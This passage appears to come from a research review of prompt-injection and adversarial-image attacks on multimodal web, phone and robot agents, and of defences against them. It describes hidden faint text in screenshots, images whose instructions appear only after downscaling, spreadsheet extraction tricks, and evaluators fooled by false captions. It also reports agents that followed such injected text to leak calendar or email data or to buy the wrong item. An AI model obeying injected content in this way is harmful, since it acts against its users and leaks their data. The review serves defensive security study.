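Some models answer questions directly from the image of a document, without a separate OCR program that an attacker could corrupt. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on two small models of this kind, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attacker had the model's weights, knew the question in advance, and tried to make the model give one of a few stock replies, such as "No Answer".

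When the attackers could make faint changes anywhere on the page, they got the exact reply they wanted for nearly 100% of the invoices with Pix2Struct and just under 80% with Donut. Donut needed a pixel limit of 32 brightness levels, four times the limit for Pix2Struct and twice what Wu and colleagues allowed. Confining the changes to a more visible patch in one corner still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

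Removing OCR therefore doesn't remove the weakness, at least when the attacker has the model's weights, but it does seem to make the attack narrower. When OCR misreads a label, the main model gets the wrong size whatever the user asks. In these tests, forging the reply to one question mostly left the other answers unchanged, and controlling several answers at once was harder. With Donut, the success rate was already close to zero for two answers. Even an attack meant only to cause wrong answers didn't work on questions the attacker hadn't prepared for.

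That helps a shopper who might ask anything, but it helps much less when a company asks the same question about every invoice, such as what amount is due. Pintore and colleagues say their method extends to false amounts, but they didn't test any. Reading without OCR also leaves the defender with no extracted text to compare with what a person sees on the page.

These results come from models with only a few hundred million parameters. Nobody seems to have attacked both an OCR pipeline and a model that reads the page directly on the same documents.

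### Text that a person can't see

An attacker can exploit accurate text recognition without gradients by writing instructions in almost the same colour as their background. This works if the software can read the text and the user can't.

A model can read text in an image without obeying it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) placed instructions in photos of a tiger and asked several models what the picture showed. All the models could recognise the words, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o and a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, followed the instructions correctly. The paper attributes this to the larger models' greater general skill at following instructions. Later training to rank instructions by source may have changed this pattern.

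The best-known case in a product involves Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave described in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* how a picture on a web page could take over the assistant. The attacker hides instructions in the picture as faint coloured text. The user, who sees nothing odd, takes a screenshot of the page with Comet's own tool and asks a question about it. Comet extracts the hidden text and passes it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The model then uses the browser's tools to carry out the attacker's instructions.

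The assistant works inside the user's browser, with the user's logins. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but this protection doesn't help if the assistant itself opens the user's email. Chaikin and Sahib warn that an injected instruction could reach banks, company systems and cloud storage this way.

Comet's code isn't public, so the researchers could say only that the text was extracted "possibly via OCR though we can't tell for sure". If a multimodal main model read the screenshot directly, the attack would look the same from outside. The case is good evidence that a model can treat hidden text in a picture as a user's request, but it doesn't show which component read the text.

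Brave also competes with Perplexity. In an earlier post, *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that Brave was developing its own browsing agent. They demonstrated the screenshot attack but gave no success rate, so it isn't clear how reliable the attack was.

Some support comes from Trail of Bits, a security firm that Perplexity hired to test Comet before its launch. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the firm reported that four prompt-injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail account through the assistant. Like Brave, it traced the problem to Comet's failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

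Brave reported the screenshot flaw on October 1, 2025, and published the details on October 21. The next day, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection an unsolved problem in a post, according to PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity had earlier said it had fixed a different flaw, which Brave disclosed in August, but it doesn't appear to have responded specifically to the screenshot finding.

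Attackers don't always need to hide the text. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou, another AI browser, had some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page that the user had only asked it to open. Faint lettering mainly keeps the user from noticing the instructions, which is unnecessary when an agent shops while its user is away. The seller of the blanket still has a reason to use it, because a marketplace moderator might notice visible text.

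### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to the model. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed that an attacker can make an image containing instructions that become readable only after it is shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and drop the rest. If a system reduces a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 this way, it keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can write a message using only those. They are scattered specks making up about 6% of the full-size photo, but they make up all of the reduced one.

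Most systems use a smoother method that blends neighbouring pixels. Each new pixel is then a weighted sum:

y = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the original pixels and the wᵢ are their weights. In bicubic scaling, a common method, 16 pixels contribute to each new one, and some count for much more than others. Suppose, to simplify, that one of them has a weight of 0.5. Brightening it by 100 levels raises the new pixel by 50 levels, but raises the average brightness of the original block by only about 6. To prepare the image, the attacker decides what the small picture should show and solves these sums backwards for changes to the large one. Trail of Bits hid its messages in dark areas of photos, where the changes were harder to see.

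The attacker needs to know how the system shrinks images, but doesn't need the model's weights. Software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, so Trail of Bits sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles through each system and identified the method from the distortions. Resizing gives the same result every time, so an attacker who knows the method can predict its output more reliably than a captioner's.

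The main demonstration used the Gemini CLI, which runs Google's model from a command line, and Zapier, a service that connects it to other applications. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The reduced version contained instructions, and the model followed them by sending the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The theft also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which allowed every tool call without the user's approval.

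Trail of Bits got the attack to work on the following other systems too:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

These were demonstrations, with no success rates reported. Vertex AI Studio made the problem worse by showing the original picture while the model received the smaller one.

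Trail of Bits first recommends not shrinking images and limiting the size of uploads instead. If a system must shrink them, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview is sensible for someone who uploads one picture to a chatbot, but it does little for an agent that looks at dozens of product photos on its own. The firm considers it more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation, which would also stop many attacks that don't involve resizing.

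Later work suggests that an attacker can improve these images by repeatedly revising them based on the model's replies. *Chameleon* (2025), which appears to share only its name with the attack that Han and colleagues tested, reports that this method succeeds in 84.5% of cases across different degrees of image reduction, compared with 32.1% for images that aren't adapted this way.

When an attack succeeds on a resized image, the model might also have been able to read a faint message in the original. To distinguish text created by resizing from text that was already there but hard to see, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tests the same image before and after resizing. It looks for cases where the instruction appears in the model's response only after resizing.

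A web agent may also be a harder target than a chatbot that accepts uploaded images. The browser first draws the seller's photo at the size the page sets, and the agent's software may then shrink the whole screenshot, so the seller would have to allow for both steps.

### What happens once the text is inside

The attacks so far depend on both whether the text gets through and whether the model acts on it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested only whether the model acts on the text, by skipping text recognition. In its scenario, an attacker puts up a printed notice in a kitchen where household robots work. GPT-4o-mini controlled the simulated robots through a system without text recognition, so the researchers pasted the notice's wording directly into the list of things a robot had observed.

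Nagaraja and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because real OCR would sometimes misread or miss the notice. The bound holds for the notices they wrote, but a better-worded notice or a model that follows instructions more readily could produce higher rates.

They measured the share of the attacker's steps that a robot completed. The shorter goal was to break a mug and an egg. The longer one was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. For comparison, they also added the same wording directly to the robot's task:

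| Wording | Two steps, as an observation | Two steps, in the task | Four steps, as an observation | Four steps, in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 20% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| False claim of authority | 50% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| False safety notice | 70% | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| Robot-style commands | 70% | 60% | 5% | 60% |

The model mostly ignored a plain instruction in its observations, but when the wording was more persuasive, where the text appeared made little difference. The four-step goal was much harder to achieve through an observation. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the robot's planner didn't incorporate the notice and kept setting ordinary kitchen tasks, which drew the robot away from the goal. Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

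A notice could also do harm without achieving the attacker's goal. When the notice read that the fridge was leaking and that the robot should use the bin instead, the robot put no food away in any of ten runs across the two channels, and it almost never managed to use the bin.

In tests with two robots, a notice in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out some of the attacker's steps in every run, although the second robot's own observations were clean. A notice in the second robot's observations never affected the first. The system chose both robots' actions in one model call, and Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that the model had already chosen the first robot's action before it read the second's notice. That can't be quite right, because a model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. Their other results fit the simpler explanation that the model tended to give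 extra jobs to a robot later in the list. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### When text extraction alone is to blame

When an agent receives an invoice as a spreadsheet, a program usually extracts the text and the model reads only that. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied what happens when the extracted text differs from what a person sees in Word, Excel or PowerPoint.

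One example of what VWA-Adv calls illusioning uses an ordinary Excel feature that displays figures in thousands. A cell containing 1,000,000 appears on screen as $1,000. Six of seven programs that extract text from spreadsheets returned 1,000,000. The file contains no instructions or hidden text, so a filter that looks for prompt injection has nothing to detect.

To check that extraction caused the wrong answers, Li kept the model and the question the same and changed only the text. The model received either the output of a common extraction program or the text from a clean version of the file:

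| What was wrong with the file | Answer from the extracted text | Answer from the clean version |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden sentence claimed a security certificate | The organisation has the certificate | No certificate mentioned |
| The extraction program skipped the footer | Maximum pressure not stated | 80 psi |
| The displayed and stored totals differed | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A hidden "un" came before "authorized" | Unauthorized | Authorized |

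GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave these answers in all ten trials. Claude checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the items added up to that total because the program had extracted them in the same way.

The result is stark partly because the models were given only the extracted text and told to use nothing else, so they couldn't have discovered the true total. The experiment shows that the fault lies in the text extraction, and it suggests that a better main model would not fix it.

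In October 2026, Li also tested eight products against the four attacks in the table and one that reorders text boxes on a slide. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. They succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant and 24% on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They succeeded in every trial on Google's Gemini assistant and 22% on the company's Antigravity agent. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the chat assistants received a general request for a summary and the coding agents received more specific tasks. But the agents' records show that Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, while the two most vulnerable agents relied on standard extraction.

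Viewing the page as displayed also helped in Notion, a document application that lets users choose a model. Grok 4.6 resisted all five attacks because it also had a vision model view the displayed document, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used only the extracted text and failed every trial. In the Comet case, by contrast, the picture carried the hidden instructions. Neither the file nor the picture is safe to rely on alone, and a mismatch between them is a useful warning.

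Li's fix, Prism, applies the display rules of the file format, so that the model receives the total as Excel shows it. This takes about half a millisecond per document. The rules don't determine some things, such as the order in which a person would read text boxes on a slide. In those cases, Prism draws the page with two different programs, has a vision model read both versions, and flags any disagreement. That takes about 12 seconds and is necessary for nearly every presentation.

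Prism stopped all five attacks and 28 further variants of the four in the table. When Li used it to check another program's output, it raised false alarms on 2.6% of 193 ordinary files. But Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and found that text half a point high got past Prism's display rules. The vision model might not be able to read such tiny text, but Li hasn't tested that. Prism also doesn't cover images, so it would do nothing about the label on the blanket.

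## Does adding an evaluator, reflection or search make an agent harder or easier to hijack?

False text can reach the main model through a caption, a text recognition program or a resized image, so a builder might add a component that checks what the agent does with it. In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two such components, an evaluator that can send the agent back for a second attempt and a value function that scores several possible actions so that a search can choose among them. Each seemed to make the agent harder to hijack when it received accurate captions and easier to hijack when it received the attacker's captions.

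### Two attempts with an evaluator in between

The evaluator reads the full record of the first attempt and either ends the run or writes a reflection for the main model's next attempt. Wu and colleagues allowed at most two attempts and, to limit the cost, tested only GPT-4o with an open captioner. Without an evaluator, the captioner attack on this agent succeeded in 31% of tasks.

"Attacked" has a narrow meaning in these tests. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack on a component by giving it the corrupted caption, and kept a component clean by giving it an accurate one. This let them deceive the main model and the evaluator separately or together. The table shows what happened when the main model received the false caption, as shares of all tasks:

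| Evaluator (GPT-4o agent, 2024) | Hijacked first attempts that ended the run | Hijacked second attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 31% |
| Clean | 18% | 7% | 25% |
| Attacked | 21% | 15% | 36% |

The 15% is what remains of the 36% after subtracting the first attempts that the evaluator accepted.

The clean evaluator accepted 18 of every 31 hijacked attempts, although its captions were accurate. One likely reason is that it checked only whether the agent had met the user's request. An agent that upvotes the attacker's post can still pass this check if it then does what the user asked.

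The attacked evaluator still rejected about a third of the hijacked attempts. If those runs had ended there, the attack success rate would have fallen from 31% to 21%, so the increase to 36% came entirely from second attempts. The evaluator also rejected more of the harmless attempts, which gave the main model another chance to act on the false caption. Misleading reflections can't account for the whole effect, because they appeared in only 6% of runs, while hijacked second attempts were eight percentage points more common than with a clean evaluator.

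In another test, only the evaluator received the false caption, while the main model's captions were accurate. The attack still succeeded in 8% of tasks. The evaluator rejected some valid attempts and wrote a misleading reflection in 9% of runs.

In the blanket example, the user wants the cheapest red blanket, and the main model correctly buys the red one for $18. The evaluator reads a caption that describes the grey $12 blanket as red, so it concludes that the agent missed a cheaper red one. It rejects the purchase and writes a reflection that recommends the $12 blanket. If the main model follows this advice, it buys the grey blanket, even though it never received the false caption.

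GPT-4o seems to have followed nearly all of the misleading reflections, if the 8% came from that 9%, but it acted on only about a third of the corrupted captions. It may have given more weight to criticism of its own work than to text from a web page. But the comparison is based on about 18 reflections. The evaluator had also filtered the attacks, because it wrote misleading reflections only where the false caption had misled it.

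### What a clean evaluator would need

An agent with one captioner normally gives the same captions to every component that needs them, so an evaluator added without other changes would also read the false caption. The 36% figure is therefore a better guide to that design than the 25% figure.

A clean evaluator helps only if the builder gives it a source that the attacker hasn't reached. A false price or seller's name could be checked against the shop's own records. The colour of a blanket would have to be checked against the photo, using a different model. This would probably stop the captioner attack, because images fitted to BLIP-2 rarely deceived agents whose closed main models wrote their own captions. It would be weaker against the CLIP attack, which made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions adversarial.

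The 36% may also be too low for an attacker who plans for the evaluator. The example texts that Wu and colleagues print are written for a model that is about to choose an action. An attacker could instead write a caption for the evaluator, such as one claiming that a correct purchase has failed. Wu and colleagues concluded that the evaluator was harder to attack than the main model, but noted that stronger attacks could change this.

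The 25% also calls for caution because it counts a hijacked first attempt as harmless if the evaluator rejects it. That makes sense on a test site that researchers can reset, or when the attacker only wants the agent to tell the user something false. But if the agent has already paid for the grey blanket, rejecting the attempt doesn't cancel the order. For attacks whose effects the agent can't undo, an evaluator that judges only finished attempts can't bring the rate below the original 31%, and second attempts can only add to it.

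### Search with a value function

An agent uses a value function at each step rather than after the whole attempt. In the version Wu and colleagues tested, the value function scores up to three actions that the main model proposes, and the search looks only one step ahead. If the agent scores an action before carrying it out, a clean value function can stop a bad purchase.

The results for the value function were much like those for the evaluator. When the main model received the false caption, a clean value function lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 26%, and an attacked one raised it to 38%. Attacks on the value function alone succeeded 8% of the time.

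The last result depends on the search itself. Wu and colleagues write that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited". Without search, a main model with accurate captions takes its top choice, clicking on the red blanket. When search requires it to propose three actions, it may include clicking on the grey blanket as an alternative. An attacked value function can then give that alternative the highest score.

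Wider searches might increase this risk, since a longer list of proposed actions is more likely to include one that suits the attacker. They would also give a clean value function more good actions to choose from. These tests used a fixed limit of three proposals, so they don't show how either effect changes as the search widens.

### How reliable are the differences?

Wu and colleagues often describe the changes in relative terms, and their figures don't quite agree. Wu and colleagues give yet another set in the abstract of an earlier workshop version. The third column below is calculated from the absolute rates:

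| Addition to the agent | Attack success rate | Relative change from 31% | Published relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean evaluator | 25% | −19% | −23% in the introduction, −22% in the workshop abstract |
| Attacked evaluator | 36% | +16% | +20% in the introduction, +15% in both abstracts |
| Clean value function | 26% | −16% | −17% in the workshop abstract |
| Attacked value function | 38% | +23% | +20% in both abstracts |

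Rounding could explain some of these gaps, but not the 23% reduction. It also can't explain why the increase for the attacked evaluator is 20% in the introduction but 15% in the abstract. The 20% may be the value function's figure, used by mistake. The direction of the results doesn't change, but the absolute rates are safer to use.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 200 tasks, 31% is 62 successful attacks and 36% is 72, so the apparent harm from an attacked evaluator comes down to ten tasks. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

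SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of tasks. For 31% and 36%, this gives 4.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 14. Wu and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, but the same calculation gives these:

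| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean evaluator against none | −6 | −15 to +3 |
| Attacked evaluator against none | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Clean value function against none | −5 | −14 to +4 |
| Attacked value function against none | +7 | −2 to +16 |
| Attacked evaluator against clean evaluator | +11 | +2 to +20 |
| Attacked value function against clean value function | +12 | +3 to +21 |

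The four comparisons with the original agent are compatible with no effect, but the last two comparisons are not. The results therefore support the claim that an evaluator or value function is worse when it reads the false caption than when it reads an accurate one. They give much weaker support to the claim that adding either component makes the original agent more or less safe.

The runs aren't independent, because each version of the agent faced the same tasks. A paired test would account for this by ignoring tasks that had the same result with and without the evaluator and comparing how many changed in each direction. If the attacked evaluator turned ten failed attacks into successes and changed nothing else, the evidence of harm would be strong, because a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. If it turned 30 failures into successes and 20 successes into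 failures, the net difference would still be ten tasks, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

The published rates imply that the attacked evaluator rejected about 20 hijacked first attempts and that about 30 second attempts were hijacked. The number of tasks whose outcome changed could therefore range from about ten, if all 20 rejected attempts were hijacked again, to about 50, if none were. A paired test would reach the usual 5% threshold if at least 15 of the 20 were hijacked again. That seems plausible, since the main model received the same false caption both times, but confirming it would require the results for each task. The calculation also assumes that the first attempts matched the original agent's runs. Most of them probably did, because Wu and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

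The test of the evaluator alone has less of this problem. Its 8% corresponds to 16 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. An agent whose captions were all accurate would seldom achieve the attacker's goal by accident, so a false caption that reaches only the evaluator appears able to hijack the agent.

### A checker that reads the attacker's text

The same weakness can appear in a checker that only follows fixed rules. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models turn an organisation's written policy into a formal graph of permissions. One link in the graph might allow doctors to edit patient records. A rule-based verifier then checks the graph against the sentences of the policy for problems such as sentences that the graph leaves out and permissions that contradict each other.

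Habib and colleagues tested the verifier by corrupting finished graphs in 918 ways, and it detected 915 of the changes. Some of the changes added a permission that no sentence in the policy supported. The original verifier missed these, so they added a rule that every permission must point to the sentence it came from, and the verifier then caught all of them.

An attacker who can edit the policy document can satisfy this rule by adding a sentence. Habib and colleagues inserted 24 such sentences into one policy. Some stated a false permission, and others implied it or gave the language models an instruction. The system produced the permission the attacker wanted in 16 cases. In 19, it produced a well-formed permission that the verifier accepts because it matches a sentence in the document.

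This resembles what happens when an evaluator reads a false caption. The check compares the result with a source that the attacker has changed. A better verifier of the same kind wouldn't help, because the permission does follow from the text.

The test is small and uses written policies instead of images. Habib and colleagues also say the 19 acceptances follow from how the verifier works, so the count doesn't measure how often a language model judging the same text would be fooled. A language model might treat an inserted sentence as suspicious, which this verifier has no rule for doing.

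The verifier also missed errors that looked reasonable. Habib and colleagues made 120 changes across four sets of policies, each widening a permission from one item to the category containing it. In a hospital system, for example, this could turn access to one item in a patient's record into access to the whole record. The verifier detected only 11 of the 120 changes because the wider permissions were valid in form and based on real sentences. This kind of mistake can happen without an attacker and resembles the wrong values that StateAct's finish gate let through.

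### Reflection on a phone

Later evidence on reflection comes from phone agents. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) ran 110 test cases on emulated Android phones. In 75 cases, a deceptive window or text message appeared while the agent was working. Another 11 used sensitive information already on the phone, and the other 24 were harmful requests from the user. A language model judged each run from its record.

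Chen and colleagues report a vulnerability rate, which is the number of full or partial attack successes divided by the number of cases in which the agent didn't simply fail for unrelated reasons. They compared two models with and without reflection, and two others with and without explicit reasoning, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it acts:

| Model (2025) | Addition | Successful attacks | Unrelated failures | Vulnerability rate |
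|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 45 | 28 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Reflection | 39 | 30 | 49% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest | None | 35 | 26 | 42% |
| GPT-5-chat-latest | Reflection | 27 | 32 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 36 | 20 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 30 | 35 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 43 | 32 | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 51 | 25 | 60% |

Reflection reduced the number of successful attacks on both models, and both completed slightly more tasks. The reductions were only six and eight cases out of 110, again within sampling error if the runs are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that reflection made GPT-4o too cautious, citing an increase in unrelated failures. These failures rose by only two cases for GPT-4o but by six for GPT-5-chat-latest, so the concern applies more to GPT-5-chat-latest.

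These results are compatible with the 2024 finding that an attacked evaluator can do harm. The deceptive windows and messages targeted the agent as a whole, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare a reflection component exposed to the attack with one that wasn't. A fake warning on a phone screen is also easier to recognise on a second look than a false but ordinary caption such as "a red blanket".

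Explicit reasoning gave no clear benefit. With reasoning, fewer attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the model also failed more often for other reasons and completed 45 tasks instead of 55. Its vulnerability rate stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seven fewer failures unrelated to the attacks, but eight more attacks succeeded. Reasoning may have helped it get further into both the tasks and the attacks.

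Changing the main model made a larger difference than either addition. GPT-5, tested without either, had a vulnerability rate of 16%, less than half that of GPT-5-chat-latest with reflection.

### Does longer reasoning protect the agent?

Other studies varied how long a model reasons instead of turning reasoning on or off. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models use more computation on each answer but didn't train them against the attacks.

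The test closest to a web agent gave the model a question and a web page that contained the answer. The attacker had added instructions to the page to output a fixed code word instead. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings, including many with several copies of the injection. It also approached zero in a more complex test, where the model received a series of web results with the injection in the last one.

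This is encouraging for goal misdirection but doesn't cover illusioning, because the attacker added instructions and left the facts on the page unchanged. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that an order to output a code word is irrelevant to the question. If the page instead describes a grey blanket as red, there is no order to notice, and careful reasoning from the false description still leads to the wrong purchase.

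Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge such limits. They say a model needs four things to respond safely: it must separate data from instructions, there must be rules about what it should do, and it must know those rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last. Where the rules were ambiguous, attackers found loopholes and extra reasoning didn't reliably help.

They also found two ways in which reasoning itself can go wrong:

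- **Too little reasoning.** An attacker can persuade the model to reason less, which makes other attacks easier. This worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** A model can get stuck in a long and useless line of thought. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in typical runs.

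Allowing more reasoning therefore helped on average, but an unusually long chain of reasoning in one run was a bad sign.

#### When the reasoning can lead to actions

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models. They fixed the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. In a prompt injection test, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The prompt told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the models having more opportunity to apply that rule.

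Wu, Xiang and colleagues criticize these results for counting only the final answer. In the reasoning itself, they found that longer chains were more likely to contain the attacker's material. One model's reasoning was free of it in about 90% of cases with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in less than 20% with 16,000. They acknowledge that this matters less for prompt injection than for attacks that try to extract a secret. An attacker who wants the agent to buy something gains nothing if the agent considers the purchase and then rejects it.

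It matters more if the model can use tools while it is still reasoning, because one bad step can then have an effect before the final answer. Suppose that each step has at least a probability p of triggering an unsafe action, whatever happened in the earlier steps. The probability of at least one such action in L steps is then at least

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 1%, the chance that the attack succeeds at least once is about 10% over ten steps and 39% over 50. The same reasoning applies to an agent that explores more actions or makes more attempts, if each one gives the attacker a real opportunity.

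The assumption that p never falls below a fixed value is strong, because a model that identifies an injection early might be safer in every later step. In the experiment, Phi-4-reason avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning and in about 87% of cases with 8,000. This supports the concern, but the decline is fairly modest for an 80-fold increase in length.

The models in this experiment couldn't call tools. Wu, Xiang and colleagues told them to write a marked call inside their reasoning and counted the unsafe calls. An agent trained to use tools might handle them more carefully, but the result is still relevant to web agents, which usually alternate between reasoning and clicking. More reasoning before each click seems less risky than more clicks, although tests that check only the final answer can't distinguish the two.

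#### When the image itself is altered

Extra reasoning helped much less with altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on photos that other researchers had altered to deceive Google's Bard. The limit on how much each pixel could change was about the same as in VWA-Adv. An attack succeeded if the model chose the wrong label. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

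Even this seven-point improvement may not come mostly from resistance to the attack. More reasoning also made the model better at labelling the unaltered photos, so some of the gain may reflect better recognition in general. The photos had also been altered to fool a different model, so an attacker with access to o1's weights could probably have done better.

McDonald and colleagues propose as an explanation that reasoning helps a model follow its rules only if the model can still understand the altered input well enough to apply them. They predict that extra reasoning will help more when the model has already seen similar attacks in training.

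They tested this on three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of training on attacked images. Each photo contained printed text with an unwanted reply, and the researchers also altered the pixels, using the model's weights, to make the model repeat that text. Some prompts included a rule to ignore text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's text:

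| Version of LLaVA | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | The attack succeeded |
| Partly hardened | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Strongly hardened | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule made a clear difference only for the strongly hardened model. These figures come from 300 steps of the attack and are averages of only two runs, so the small difference for the partly hardened model is not meaningful, but the gap between the first and last rows is large. Telling an ordinary model to ignore text in an image did nothing to stop an attacker who had its weights.

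McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, on the photos altered to deceive Bard. Longer reasoning gave the original model little protection, but it helped significantly after they hardened the model's vision encoder. One photo showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the hardened model's reasoning and four times in the original's, which concluded that the snout was absent and led to the wrong answer.

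This suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning could depend on which component the seller attacked. An image altered to deceive BLIP-2 usually still looks normal to the main model, as GPT-4V's accurate descriptions showed, so a main model that reasons for longer might compare the caption with the photo and notice that the blanket is grey. If the CLIP attack succeeds, the main model itself sees a red blanket, and further reasoning starts from the same mistake. None of these studies tested reasoning with a false caption beside a photo, so it is only a reasonable guess that longer reasoning would help in that case. The phone tests are a reason for caution, because the models could see the deceptive windows clearly and reasoning still didn't reliably help.

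## Which defences reduce these attacks, and at what cost?

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, the first version of their study, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) recommended that builders compare the outputs of different components, give captions less authority than the user's request, and measure ordinary performance alongside security. In the later version, they tested several defences on the GPT-4o agent with an open captioner. The captioner attack had hijacked this agent in 31% of tasks.

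### Warnings and paraphrasing

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the main model's instructions. This didn't help GPT-4o in 2024, and later studies differ on how much warnings help. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with deceptive screen elements such as forged system alerts. A prompt that put safety first lowered the attack success rate but didn't bring it to zero.

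*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* found no benefit from three published warnings. Its attacks are pop-ups that make an ordinary request, such as to sign in again, and lead to an attacker's page or download. Without a defence, the attacker reached the final goal in 92% of runs when the agent saw only screenshots and 89% when it also read the page structure. With the warnings, the rates were 97% to 99% with screenshots alone and 89% to 94% with the page structure as well.

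Worked examples of safe behaviour did better, but only on the screenshot agent, where they cut the rate to 37%. The rate stayed at 91% on the other agent.

By contrast, security instructions alone cut attack success from 41% to 8% in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker in that study wanted the agent to reveal private data such as passwords, so a warning could name what the agent must not do. Pop-ups that hide their purpose are harder for the model to recognise, and a caption that reads "a red blanket" contains no request it could refuse.

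Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords text before the main model reads it. This can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. It lowered the attacks' success rate from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. The weak effect makes sense because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, whether that text is an order to upvote a post or a caption that wrongly describes the grey blanket as red.

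### Checking captions or removing them

A consistency check worked much better. The main model captioned each image itself and gave its own description priority over any conflicting text. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero, because images optimised against the captioner rarely worked on other models.

This defence requires an extra call to the main model for every image, usually more than ten per page, which removes the saving that led builders to use a small captioner.

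A builder could instead check only the item the agent is about to buy. That might catch the grey blanket, but any instruction in its caption would already have reached the main model.

A check that looks only for contradictions between an image and its caption could miss false claims that the image can't disprove. For example, a photo of a jet ski doesn't contradict a caption that gives a false price for it. The agent's builder could discard the captioner's text, but then the captioner would serve no purpose.

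The CLIP attack remains a threat because it can corrupt captions that the main model writes itself. Wu and colleagues measured a 19% success rate with self-captioning. They put the upper bound at 38%, the share of GPT-4o's own captions that the attack corrupted.

Removing the captions also stops the captioner attack, and it needs no extra calls. The cost is that the agent may complete fewer of the user's tasks. These are the benign success rates from the first version of the study:

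| Main model (2024) | Separate captioner | Self-captioning | No captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 64% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 74% | 73% |

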